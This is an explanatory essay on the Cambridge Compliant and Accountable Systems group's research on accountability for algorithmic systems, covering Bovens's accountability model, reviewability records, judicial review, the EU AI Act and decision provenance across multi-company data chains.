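# Cambridge research on accountable and reviewable algorithmic systems

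## The Cambridge group and its idea of accountability

The Compliant and Accountable Systems group, which began at the University of Cambridge, brings together computer scientists and lawyers to study how organisations can answer for the automated and AI systems they build, buy and use. The computer scientist Jat Singh leads it, and the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe has written many of its main papers with him. The group's work starts from the problem that when a computer helps decide who gets a loan or a council flat, several people and often several companies have contributed to the result, and it can be hard to find one who must explain it.

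In *Towards accountable algorithmic systems*, a short essay for a Cambridge research network, Singh gives the example of students who protested in the summer of 2020 against grades that an algorithm had allocated. A student who had received the whole formula, with every input and weight, could have checked the arithmetic. But she still would not have known who chose to use a formula, who reviewed the results before they went out, or who had the power to change her grade, because these are facts about people and institutions that the model does not contain.

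### Bovens's model of accountability

The group took its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the European Union, which critics often called unaccountable without saying what accountability would require. He therefore proposed a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

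Giving an account usually involves three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did and what the results were, and after a failure it must also give reasons. The forum then questions the actor because the information seems inadequate or the conduct seems wrong. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. Bovens argues that sanctions must also be possible, even if the forum never imposes one, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. Some scholars would call the relationship accountability without that possibility, as long as the reporting and debate have taken place. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Consequences can include a fine or a ruined reputation.

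If a city council uses software to score housing applications, and a caseworker turns a family down because of a low score, the council is the actor. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by the forum to which an actor answers, and all of them could apply to the council at once.

| Kind of accountability | Typical forum | What the forum might ask the council |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, voters, the media | Why did the council buy this software? |
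| Legal | Courts | Did the council have the power to decide in this way, and did it follow the law? |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen | Did officials handle the family's application properly? |
| Professional | Peers and professional associations | Did the caseworker exercise the judgement that the job requires? |
| Social | Charities, interest groups, clients, the public | Which families do the scores put at a disadvantage? |

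These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A council could satisfy its auditor and lose in court over the same decision. The family sits mostly in the bottom row, social accountability, which Bovens doubts most. Public panels and interest groups often have no means of judging an agency or imposing anything on it, so he leaves open whether social accountability is yet full accountability. Protesting students are in much the same position unless they can bring in a court, a regulator or a minister.

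Forums face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible for everything, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation liable because they then do not have to work out each person's part. This works well enough for a council acting alone, but less well if one company wrote the software, a second runs it on its own computers and a third supplied the data, since the forum must find out which organisations were involved before it can hold any of them to account. Much of the Cambridge group's research concerns that situation.

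### Transparency and accountability, models and systems

Bovens firmly distinguishes accountability from transparency, though calls for accountable algorithms often turn into calls for transparency. Accountability requires openness because forums need information, but an organisation can be open without any particular forum scrutinising it. The council could publish its scoring code without having to answer to anyone. Singh similarly argues in his essay that better transparency will not by itself remove the imbalance of information and power between those who use algorithmic systems and those who oversee them or live with the results. It can, however, help overseers and affected people ask better questions.

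*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) points out that the law usually requires information about which organisations are involved, what is broadly happening to people's data, and what risks a system carries, but seldom full disclosure of its internal workings. At this stage the group's definition of accountability was looser than Bovens's. The paper describes accountability as apportioning responsibility for an occurrence and determining who owes an explanation, and also connects it with tools that let operators intervene in a system or let users set limits on it. Bovens would class some of those tools as control, which he treats as a wider category than accountability because it includes ways of steering conduct, such as direct orders, that don't require anyone to justify anything.

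By 2021 the group had adopted the stricter model. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use Bovens's scheme as the researcher Maranke Wieringa had interpreted it for algorithms. Under this model, the information in any record or disclosure must be good enough for a forum to deliberate on it and, if necessary, impose consequences.

The same paper distinguishes a model from an algorithmic system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into a score or a prediction. An algorithmic system is the software together with the people, organisations and procedures involved in building, running and using it. The anthropologist Nick Seaver calls such systems "arrangements of people and code". In the housing case, the model produces the score, while the system also includes the official who wrote the specification, the supplier who picked the training data,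 the rule that sends low scores to the refusal pile, and the caseworker who has a few minutes to look at each file.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that things often go wrong outside the model, for instance when an organisation uses a sound model for a bad purpose or designs around a false assumption. Yet much research has focused on explaining models. To show what that research leaves out, they borrow a classification of opacity from Jenna Burrell and John Danaher. A system may be opaque because its mathematics does not match human reasoning (intrinsic opacity), because the reader lacks technical training (illiterate opacity), or because a company is protecting its commercial interests (intentional opacity). Explaining a model helps mainly with the first two. Intentional opacity prevented an applicant in Australia from finding out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because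 the software belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

Cobbe and colleagues add their own category, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people running a system never think to record how they commissioned, tested or used it. This is perhaps the most useful idea in this part of the paper, because an organisation can fix the problem without any advance in machine learning.

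Their second complaint is that explanations leave the work to the person affected. A refused applicant who is given an account of the model still has to understand it, spot the fault and mount a challenge, often against an organisation she had no real choice about dealing with. They suggest that most people care more about what a decision process is for and what it does to them than about the inner workings of machine learning.

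There is still a case for examining the model itself. In a University of Cambridge article from early 2018, the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller said that in settings such as criminal justice, people need to be able to ask why a system reached its conclusion so that they can check the process and challenge the result. If the housing model marks families down for living in a particular postcode, somebody will have to examine the model to find that out. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations are useful, especially for the engineers who maintain models, but they argue that explaining the model cannot replace an account of the whole process. That seems right, although they support it with argument and examples and do not measure how often the fault lies outside the model.

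### The people and the line of work

Singh took a doctorate at Cambridge in distributed systems and security, studied some law, and ran a medical IT start-up. Much of his commercial work was in health and the courts, where rules about records are strict. According to his University of Cambridge page, he is now a Research Professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology and a professor at RC-Trust, a German research centre for trustworthy data science and security, where his appointment is at the University of Duisburg-Essen. RC-Trust lists his chair's subject as the accountability of data science and security systems, and the group now spans Cambridge and RC-Trust.

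Cobbe came from law and wrote her doctorate at Queen's University, Belfast, on the use of machine learning in commercial and state internet surveillance, then joined the group as a researcher. Cambridge now lists her as Associate Professor in Law and Technology in its Faculty of Law, so she has left the group's home department, but she and Singh were still publishing together in 2025. An older team page of the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group lists members from several fields. Chris Norval had trained in human-computer interaction. Heleen Janssen, another lawyer, had been a policy adviser and legislator in the Dutch interior ministry from 2004 to 2018. Michelle Seng Ah Lee was writing a doctorate on fairness in machine learning while working part-time at the consultancy Deloitte.

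The research slightly predates the group, which was new in 2018. It began with *Responsibility & Machine Learning* (2016), which Singh wrote with the lawyer Ian Walden and the computer scientists Jon Crowcroft and Jean Bacon. Its subtitle was "Part of a Process", and the later papers have kept that view while covering steadily more of the process. In 2018 Singh, Cobbe and three co-authors addressed accountability in the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday devices. Decision provenance, a proposal to record the data flows that lead to a decision and the decision's effects, followed at the end of that year. Cobbe's 2019 article on judicial review of automated government decisions laid the groundwork for reviewability, the proposal that organisations keep records of a whole decision process so that others can assess it.

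From 2020 the group also studied AI as a service, in which a provider runs models that customers use over a network. That led to a 2023 paper by Cobbe, Michael Veale and Singh on algorithmic supply chains, in which several organisations together produce, deploy and use one system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites that paper for the point that responsibility for complex, modular AI now falls on many actors. *Accountability Capture* (2025), by Shreya Chappidi with Norval, Cobbe, Singh and Anjali Mazumder, still builds on Bovens's definition of accountability and examines how record-keeping changes the organisations that do it.

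Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge funding from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the insurer Aviva, and Microsoft, through the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre. Singh's project list also names the Information Commissioner's Office (the British data protection regulator), the Economic and Social Research Council, and the Global Partnership on AI as funders. Microsoft sells AI as a service, one of the things the group studies, so its funding is relevant to readers of the group's papers on that subject.

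### The Trust and Technology Initiative

Singh wrote his essay for a network that began in early 2018, when the University of Cambridge reported that he and his colleagues had started a Strategic Research Initiative on Trustworthy Technologies. By its launch event that year, it had become the Trust & Technology Initiative. Its launch booklet listed three aims: to explore trust and distrust in relation to internet technologies, society and power; to inform the design and governance of new technology during its development; and to promote informed, critical voices on the subject.

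Singh co-chaired the Trust & Technology Initiative with Simon Moore, a professor of computer engineering, and Cobbe, also a member of Singh's group, was its coordinator. The group is listed first in the research directory on the initiative's website, which also carries three essays on its themes. The initiative's 2019 booklet included a piece titled "Compliant and Accountable Systems", and Singh's essay on algorithmic systems appeared in the initiative's *Digital Future(s)* (2020).

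In that essay Singh introduces reviewability briefly and gives more space to a second theme, "rights engineering", meaning that systems should both respect people's rights and help people use them. European data protection law, for example, gives individuals rights over how organisations process their personal data, but Singh finds that compliance is patchy and exercising the rights can be cumbersome.

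The initiative brought people together but does not seem to have funded the research. Cobbe and colleagues do not name it in their acknowledgements, and Singh does not name it as a funder in his project list, though he gives no funder for a few projects, including an early seed grant. These omissions would prove little by themselves, but they fit the organisers' description of the initiative as a "big tent" for volunteers from different disciplines. The organisers also offered researchers help with developing proposals and securing resources, which makes most sense if the money was to come from elsewhere.

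It is unclear whether the initiative is still active. Its website remains online with the directory, the essays and a mailing list, but the 2020 booklet describes the committees as those of "2018-2020", which suggests that a term had ended. Singh's current Cambridge page doesn't mention the initiative. His RC-Trust profile calls him its co-chair, but the profile is undated and also describes him as newly appointed, so it may well be out of date.

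## Reviewability and the records it calls for

When someone challenges a public body's decision in an English court, the judge usually examines how the body reached the decision, not whether it was right. Cobbe and colleagues modelled reviewability on this practice. They call for records covering everything from the first plan to automate a decision to its consequences for people. Judges have long reviewed officials' decisions without being able to observe their thinking, and Cobbe and colleagues think courts and regulators could review machine learning in much the same way.

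### How judges review decisions

In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, told government lawyers that a court reviewing a public body's decision typically considers whether the procedure was flawed, whether the body exceeded its legal powers, or whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses. The court does not normally make the decision again itself.

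Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but a statute or fairness in particular circumstances can impose one. In *Doody*, for example, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's tariff must show "how his mind is working". If a body had to give reasons when it made a decision, judges are reluctant to let it change them later, especially when no record from the time supports the new reasons. Sales would apply the same caution to automated decisions, but would leave some room for later explanations because it may be hard to produce reasons from such systems at the time of the decision.

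In 2019, it was still unclear how administrative law would apply to machine learning. In *Administrative law and the machines of government*, Cobbe (2019) combined administrative law with data protection law and a technical account of automated systems to draw up questions for judges and lawyers. One group concerns relevant and irrelevant considerations. A public body must consider everything the law requires it to and ignore whatever the law excludes.

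With a human official, a judge can look in the file for what the official considered. In a machine-learning system, considerations can enter at several points. If past officials treated claimants of one nationality with suspicion, a model trained on their decisions may learn the same pattern. A statute may require a public body to consider the costs of a disability, but the model cannot take them into account if the claim form has no box for them. The output itself becomes a consideration once an official reads it. Sales warns officials against following a system's output while ignoring other relevant factors, and against using it for a decision it was never intended to support. He thinks courts should examine how accurate the system is in live use and how uncertain the link is between its inputs and its prediction. A judge can't work these things out from a refusal letter, so the people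 building or running the system have to record them as they work.

Judicial review applies to bodies acting in a public capacity, but reviewability uses only its method, so a bank could keep the same records as a council. The bank's customers would need another forum, such as a financial regulator, to use those records.

### The four stages and twelve steps

Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The stages contain twelve steps in all, and each needs its own records.

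Commissioning covers procurement, problem definition and impact assessment. Senior managers, purchasing staff and lawyers do most of this work, often with a supplier. Their records would include the tender and contract, a statement of the system's purpose and assumptions, and an assessment of whom it might harm. Organisations already produce some of these documents, since data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. They are less likely to have recorded why they wanted to automate the decision.

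Engineers and data scientists do most of the model building, which consists of data collection, pre-processing, training and testing. They would record where the data came from and whom it covers, how they cleaned and labelled it, which type of model they chose and what they trained it to optimise. For testing, they would record the data they used, the error rates they found and who decided that the results were good enough. Machine-learning researchers have devised standard forms for some of these records, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for a model's performance and intended uses.

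The decision-making stage consists of deployment, use and consequences. During deployment, managers and technical staff put the model into service, choose the score at which it raises a flag, and train the people who will work with it. When caseworkers use the model, the log should hold the input, the output, the model version and what the caseworker did with the result for each case. To cover consequences, the organisation also has to record whether a payment stopped, whether the person appealed and who won. This step is easy to neglect because an appeal may reach a different department months later.

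Investigation consists of audit and disclosure. Internal auditors, outside auditors and regulators examine the system, and the organisation records what they looked at, what they found and what it changed in response. It also records what it disclosed, to whom, and what it withheld. A later reviewer can then check the investigation as well as the decision. If an audit finds a serious fault, the organisation may have to return to commissioning and reconsider whether to use the system.

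### What makes a record useful

An organisation could follow all twelve steps and still produce records that help nobody. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for "contextually appropriate" information, which must be relevant to the kind of accountability at issue, accurate, proportionate to the transparency that the situation requires, and comprehensible to the forum that receives it. The appropriate records vary with the forum. An engineer looking for a fault might want the full log of a training run, while a tribunal deciding one claim would probably learn more from a page on what the model was for and how staff were supposed to use it.

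The test of proportionality guards against recording too much. A regulator who receives a million lines of log data may never find the ones that matter, and an organisation with something to hide could deliberately send too many records. Detailed logs also contain personal data about claimants and the staff whose every click they capture.

Recording too little leads to unwitting opacity, where information is missing because nobody thought to write it down. Sales lists the other three kinds of opacity but not this one, though it may be the hardest for a court to fix afterwards. A judge can order a company to show its code in confidence, or hear an expert explain it, but cannot order anyone to produce a document that doesn't exist. In judicial review, the courts also rely heavily on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to explain the relevant facts fully, even those that hurt its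 case. A body that kept no records may be unable to do this, however honest it is.

Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* describes how the Public Law Project, a legal charity, investigated a triage tool at the Home Office. Through freedom of information requests, the charity learned that the tool was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and that bias in its historic training data was a continuing concern. From letters written before a possible court case, it then learned that the tool used six criteria instead of the earlier eight, and that staff had been obliged to review every "red" referral since "at least the end of 2021". It remained unclear whether the six included the criteria the charity had already identified, which a dated record of each change to the system would have shown. Delay matters because claimants normally have at most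 three months to apply for judicial review, a limit that Sales thinks courts should extend more readily when the decision came from an automated system.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a council buys a model that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent. In one week it flags 100 claims. Staff accept 98 of the flags, each within seconds. The council stops payments on those 98 claims, and one of the claimants asks why.

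She might learn from an explanation of the model that a recent change of address and irregular earnings pushed her score over the threshold, and that with steady earnings she would have stayed below it. That would help her, particularly if the council has her address wrong. But she would still think that an official had looked at her claim and agreed with the model. A reviewer would need the records in the table to find out what had happened.

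| Step | Record | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Project brief | The council wanted a list of claimants to telephone and had no plan to stop payments automatically |
| Data collection | Description of the training data | Most examples came from past investigations of people in casual work |
| Testing | Supplier's test report | The supplier tested the model only on claims from another region |
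| Deployment | Staff guidance | Managers set a target of 60 flags an hour |
| Use | Log with times | Staff accepted 98 of 100 flags, each within seconds |
| Consequences | Appeal decisions | The council later restored 40 of the 98 payments |

The log alone would not prove that anything had gone wrong, because a competent official might rightly accept nearly all of the model's flags in seconds if they were obvious duplicates. The log points to a failure only when read alongside the appeal decisions, and the staff guidance suggests why the officials hurried. A reviewer who had only the explanation might conclude that the model weighs irregular earnings too heavily and ask the supplier to adjust it. That would improve the model somewhat, but the officials would still click "accept" as they had before.

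The records also matter legally. Sales suggests that automation could be lawful where a human exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. A few seconds per claim is poor evidence that these conditions were met. The project brief points to a separate problem, because the council used a score meant for choosing whom to telephone as grounds for stopping payments.

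Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that many government systems are only partly automated and leave a human in the loop. They examine the risk of automation bias, a well-documented tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Officials could show this bias without being lazy.

### Whether explanations are insufficient

The example favours records over explanations because most of its faults lie outside the model. If the model had instead used a claimant's nationality, an explanation might have exposed the problem at once, while a reviewer with the records would have had to find it in a list of inputs. Records and explanations also overlap, since the list of inputs is both a record from model building and part of an explanation, and the organisation could store the explanation of each decision in the log of use.

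Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations leave the affected person to find the fault, but records could burden her just as much. A claimant who receives a procurement file is no better placed than one who receives a chart of the model's inputs, and will probably find it harder to read. They would have to answer that the records are mainly for forums with the expertise and power to use them, such as courts and regulators. This is reasonable, but it makes reviewability depend on those forums taking an interest, and an explanation in the refusal letter may prompt a claimant to complain to one.

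Comparing a single explanation with a complete set of twelve records is also uneven, because few organisations will have all twelve, and an incomplete set could miss the step that went wrong. The central argument still survives these objections, because a reviewer could not learn from any explanation of a model that an official spent four seconds on a claim or that managers had set a target. In a 2020 paper, Cobbe and Singh called reviewability an "alternative approach" to explanations. The 2021 version is more modest and easier to defend. It claims that explanations help with some concerns but often give regulators too little information about the wider process.

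Public bodies that keep good process records may still have to explain automated decisions to people. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that data protection law requires organisations to clearly explain the logic and consequences of these decisions.

### Traceability and the misplacing of blame

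At the 2021 conference where Cobbe and colleagues presented their framework, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll addressed the same problem by proposing traceability, the principle that people should be able to understand a system's outputs from how it was designed and developed. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues summarise his proposal as a set of conditions, including an open design process and reproducible results, along with tools such as structured logs. They built on reviewability instead because they thought traceability did not give designers a structured framework that was easy to follow.

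Traceability and reviewability are close, and an engineer could use Kroll's tools to produce many of the records that reviewability calls for. Traceability is about whether someone can follow an output back through the design. Reviewability puts more emphasis on matters that might never show up in an output, such as why the council wanted the system. Both leave the judging to somebody else. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software built with AI agents, notes that engineering standards define traceability ambitiously, so that each part of a product should establish its reason for existing, but that the traced record can't show whether the reason is good enough.

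Lima and colleagues criticise explanations more strongly than Cobbe and colleagues do, because they think that explanations a system produces after its decision can make accountability worse. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may attract blame that belongs to its designers. Explanations can also make the people subject to a decision look responsible for it. If the council tells the claimant that steady earnings would have kept her below the threshold, being flagged may seem to be her own fault, though she has no real control over the model or perhaps over her earnings. Designers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility.

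Lima and colleagues organise their remedy around the stages of reviewability. During commissioning, they would also ask whether the system needs explanations at all, and they would prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly to opaque models with explanations attached. During model building, designers would test the explanations on the staff who will use them and the people they affect. Lima and colleagues want the law to set everyone's responsibilities, which should be clear by the time the system is deployed.

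The argument about blame is plausible but indirect. Lima and colleagues draw on experiments in which people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions, and on theories of how reasons affect blame. They did not run an experiment comparing a system that explains itself with one that does not. Their paper shows that other researchers found the twelve steps useful for organising an argument, but it does not show that an organisation could use them to run a system.

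### The limits of records

Cobbe and colleagues do not expect reviewability to produce accountability by itself. Bovens's model also requires a forum with the power to impose consequences, which records cannot provide. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view of audits and documentation standards in general. These practices give reviewers a baseline for spotting departures from expected behaviour, but do not guarantee that anyone will answer for those departures.

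The records also won't necessarily expose a harmful business model. A company could carefully document every step of a system that profits from selling expensive credit to people who can't afford it, and a reviewer might find that the system worked as the company intended. Legislators or a regulator with wider powers would have to decide whether the company should be in that business. Getting organisations to keep the records is also a practical problem. Cobbe and Singh wrote in 2020 that significant research was needed on how to implement the idea, and the 2021 paper specifies what to record but does not test the framework in a working organisation.

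### Uptake by courts and regulators

The Compliant and Accountable Systems research group soon offered its framework to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021), dated 16 March, was the group's reply to a call for information from the authority. The group said that the authority's paper on algorithmic harms concentrated on the technology, and urged it to seek information about the people and organisations as well. The group also stated that reviewability applied to algorithmic systems in general, although the framework paper had discussed only automated decisions.

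There is no sign that the authority acted on the submission. It later worked on algorithms with the financial, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum's 2022 paper lists regulators' options, including issuing guidance, imposing fines and "mandating new practices". A regulator could use that last option to require the kind of records the group wants.

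Scholars and at least one senior judge have cited the group's legal work. Drake and colleagues (2021), in an article on law and AI policy, list both the 2019 article and the 2021 framework in their references. Sales cites Cobbe's 2019 article in his lecture when he says that courts may find automation unsuitable where officials must use discretion case by case. He also expects evidence in judicial review to shift towards documents from the design of automated systems, which is close to what reviewability recommends. But he doesn't mention the framework, and a lecture isn't legally binding. No regulator or court appears to have adopted reviewability as its own standard.

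*The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least 55 automated systems in British government and proposes making algorithmic auditing part of the duty of candour. This would give judges some of the same information in a different way.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, comes closest to turning such a framework into legal duties. For systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits, the provider must prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The documentation covers the system's purpose, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, where the training data came from, how the provider labelled and cleaned it, and the test results. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the companies and public bodies involved must generally keep the logs they control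 for at least six months.

These duties cover model building well and the other stages less completely. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, which covers part of commissioning, but the Act does not require them to record why they chose to automate or how they picked the supplier. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires logs to identify the humans who checked a match. It sets no such minimum for benefit systems, so if the invented council were in the EU, it might comply with the logging rules without recording how long its staff spent on each flag.

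Under the Act, people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, while authorities can obtain the technical documentation on request. A supporter of reviewability might similarly recommend giving explanations to individuals and process records to regulators.

The resemblance is probably not due to influence. The European Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, only weeks after Cobbe and colleagues presented their framework, and EU product-safety law had long required manufacturers to keep technical files. Lima and colleagues criticised the proposal for letting designers "wash their hands" of responsibility by assessing themselves against standards that industry could lobby to shape. Britain has no equivalent statute, as LOTI points out, so a British council's duties to keep such records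 come mainly from data protection, equality and administrative law.

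## Decision provenance, audit and the effects of keeping records

The twelve steps of reviewability suit a council that has access to its own files, but they are harder to apply when the data behind a decision has passed through four companies, none of which can see what the others did with it. Singh and colleagues had already proposed a technique for such cases, called decision provenance. They posted a first version of their paper in April 2018, and *IEEE Access* published it in 2019.

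Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, what happened to it and where it went next. Scientists keep such records so that others can reproduce their results. Singh and colleagues wanted to record the data flows that lead to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, across every system involved. They compare this to tracking parts through a product supply chain, which helps manufacturers answer to regulators and customers for materials bought from suppliers.

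The proposal rests on the idea that data flows link the parts of connected systems. A sensor reading, a completed web form and a command to a machine are all data flows, so an investigator who can follow them can find each component and then the organisation that runs it. But organisations usually lose sight of data once it leaves their systems, which can cause them legal problems. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may use personal data only in ways compatible with the purposes it was collected for, and a company that got the data from another firm may not know those purposes.

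### Following a faulty reading

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chain of systems. A sensor feeds a predictive model, and a datastore keeps the model's output. A program queries the datastore and passes the result, with another input, to a second model that triggers an action. A different organisation might run each part. Singh and colleagues suggest a smart home as a possible setting but do not work through a failure, so the details here are invented. Suppose the sensor is a thermometer in an elderly man's flat, and it has stuck at 9°C.

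| Step | Who runs it | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometer sends a reading | Sensor company | The device, the time and the figure of 9°C |
| The first model predicts the flat's temperature for the day | Analytics company | The reading it used, the model version and the prediction |
| The datastore keeps the prediction | Cloud provider | When the prediction arrived and which program sent it |
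| A program fetches the prediction and adds a weather forecast | Heating company | Which prediction and which forecast it fetched |
| The second model turns the heating to maximum | Heating company | Both inputs, the model version and the command |

The man's daughter finds the flat at 31°C and complains to the heating company. Its engineer starts from the command in the records and sees that the second model had two inputs, a weather forecast and the first model's prediction. The forecast was right, so the engineer traces the prediction back through the first model to a thermometer that has sent the same figure for three days. Without the records, she would probably have begun by testing her own company's model, which was working properly.

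She can also trace the error forward. If an energy supplier used the same predictions to set the man's monthly payments, the amount is wrong and the supplier has no reason to suspect it. The analytics company may also have added the readings to the training data for its next model, so replacing the thermometer might not remove the error.

Software could also check the history of a piece of data before acting on it, and block the flow if something looks wrong. The heating company might tell its program to reject any prediction based on a sensor whose reading has not changed for twelve hours, and to heat the flat to 20°C instead. Singh and colleagues suggest several such rules. A system could refuse data that came through an unreliable organisation, keep live data away from a model trained on data from a recognisably different source, or withhold a person's data from a model unless she has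 agreed to solely automated decisions. Such rules catch only faults that somebody anticipated, and a badly chosen rule could leave the flat cold.

Finding the source of the error doesn't settle who should be liable for it. The sensor company may have sold a bad thermometer, but the analytics company should perhaps have noticed three days of identical readings. Pasquier and Eyers (2016), in *Information Flow Audit for Transparency and Compliance*, discuss a similar case in which an automated command causes a fire in a customer's home. They draw a graph that connects the command to the devices, the processing steps and four service providers. They accept that the graph may not be enough to determine responsibility, but it identifies everyone involved. That is useful to a company that cannot see past its immediate suppliers, a limit the Cambridge group later called the accountability horizon.

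### Two ways to capture provenance

Engineers distinguish between disclosed and observed provenance. With disclosed provenance, developers add code to the application that records what it does. The analytics company's developers might program theirs to record that a prediction concerned a particular flat and came from version 3 of the model. These records are easy to interpret, but they contain only what the developers thought to include. If a colleague later adds a shortcut that sends readings straight to a business partner, the program may not record those transfers.

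With observed provenance, the platform beneath the application keeps the records. An operating system, for example, can log every time a program reads a file or sends data to another program, whether or not the developer cooperates. This would probably catch the shortcut. However, the logs are huge, and they show that a process read a file but not why. Recording also stops at the edge of the platform, unless the next company records its own data flows in a form that someone can match to these logs. Singh and colleagues expect that most systems will need both methods, and that people will still have to write some things down, such as what an employee intended.

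Pasquier and Eyers report that a Cambridge prototype for observed capture, built into the Linux operating system, added 3.6% overhead to applications and worked with most existing software unchanged. Two other teams had reported overheads of 2.5% and 2.7%. Storage is a bigger problem, because the system may record every flow. The prototype saves space by recording only data that a policy marks as sensitive, and engineers could also compress long chains into a single entry. But either method may lose information that an investigator later needs.

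Observed records are also hard to read. Pasquier and Eyers admit that a systems engineer might understand their diagrams of processes and files while an auditor learns nothing useful from them. Searching the records automatically may work better. Their example uses the French data protection regulator's recommendations on smart electricity meters, which allow a company to pass on customers' data freely only once it is anonymous. An auditor could search for any path from a customer's meter to an outside company that skips the anonymising step. Such a path would break the rule unless the customer had consented.

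Records from different companies need a common format before they can be combined. Singh and colleagues point to PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the heating example, the reading and the prediction are entities, running the first model is an activity, and the analytics company is an agent. If all the companies used PROV, the engineer's software could join their records into one chain.

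Developers can extend PROV for particular fields. *Principled and Automated Approach for Investigating AR/VR Attacks* (2025) presents RealityCheck, a system that adds categories for augmented and virtual reality so that investigators can trace attacks on AR and VR devices. A common format makes records easier to combine but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

### Whether the records can be trusted

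Singh and colleagues propose decision provenance but report no trial of it and do not measure its drawbacks or benefits. They call for more research on how to capture records consistently, join them across organisations and present them to people who are not engineers. The Linux prototype is encouraging because it shows that a platform can record data flows with fairly little overhead, but following a decision through several companies with competing interests is much harder.

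The main difficulty is that the companies that would keep the records are also the ones that might be blamed. If the analytics company expects to pay for the overheated flat, it has a reason to leave out the step where it failed to check the readings. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but also note that companies may want good records to prove they did nothing wrong. That incentive is strongest for companies that expect the records to clear them.

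*Towards Accountable Systems*, a seminar report by Eyers, Millard and colleagues (2018), notes that when companies refuse to cooperate, investigators have to infer what happened from whatever they can observe themselves, such as traffic on the home network. Full openness also carries risks for privacy, security and business secrets, so the seminar's working group on provenance suggested that a company might keep detailed records for itself and give others a more abstract version. However, outsiders would then have to trust the company's summary.

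The seminar report also gives an example in which missing records could mislead an investigator. A mattress sensor should prompt an alert to carers when someone has been in bed for more than ten hours, but no alert arrives. The working group concludes that if the records contain no data from the sensor, the sensor is faulty, and that if the data arrived but the system still did the wrong thing, the decision model is at fault. But the records could also be empty because logging failed or somebody deleted the entries.

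How provenance is captured affects whom an investigator has to trust. Pasquier and Eyers explain that disclosed provenance requires trust in every application, while observed provenance requires trust only in the recording platform. Having to trust only the platform helps if a neutral cloud provider runs it, but much less if the provider is under suspicion. Singh and colleagues recommend secure logging, which makes tampering easier to detect, and attestation, which lets a machine prove what software it is running. These methods protect the records that exist, but a company could still run part of its process on a machine that records nothing.

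### RAInS and the audit of augmented reality

The Cambridge group continued this work in Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems (RAInS), a project led by the University of Aberdeen with Cambridge, Oxford and Heriot-Watt. Singh was one of its investigators. The project aimed to build an "accountability fabric", a shared set of provenance records that developers, auditors and others could use to check an AI system. One of its three research grants also supported the decision provenance paper, the group's audit toolkit for mobile devices and its 2025 study of record-keeping.

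The toolkit came out of work on augmented, mixed and virtual reality (collectively, XR). Augmented reality apps lay digital images over a view of the real world. If an image hides an open manhole and the user falls in, an investigator will want to know what the screen showed, what the camera recorded and whether a remote service had failed. Cloete, Norval and Singh (2020), in *A call for auditable Virtual, Augmented and Mixed Reality*, surveyed developers about the data they recorded and the tools they used. They found that suitable audit tools were lacking, and that the few developers who considered wider audit questions often had to build their own.

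*Auditable Augmented/Mixed/Virtual Reality* (Cloete, Norval and Singh, 2021) presents Droiditor, an open-source toolkit the group built for Android devices. It can record the screen, camera, sound, sensors, user controls and network connections. Droiditor combines features of both capture methods, since a developer has to add it to the app but it can then record things the app never uses. A navigation app may not need the microphone, for instance, but a recording could reveal that a siren had distracted the user.

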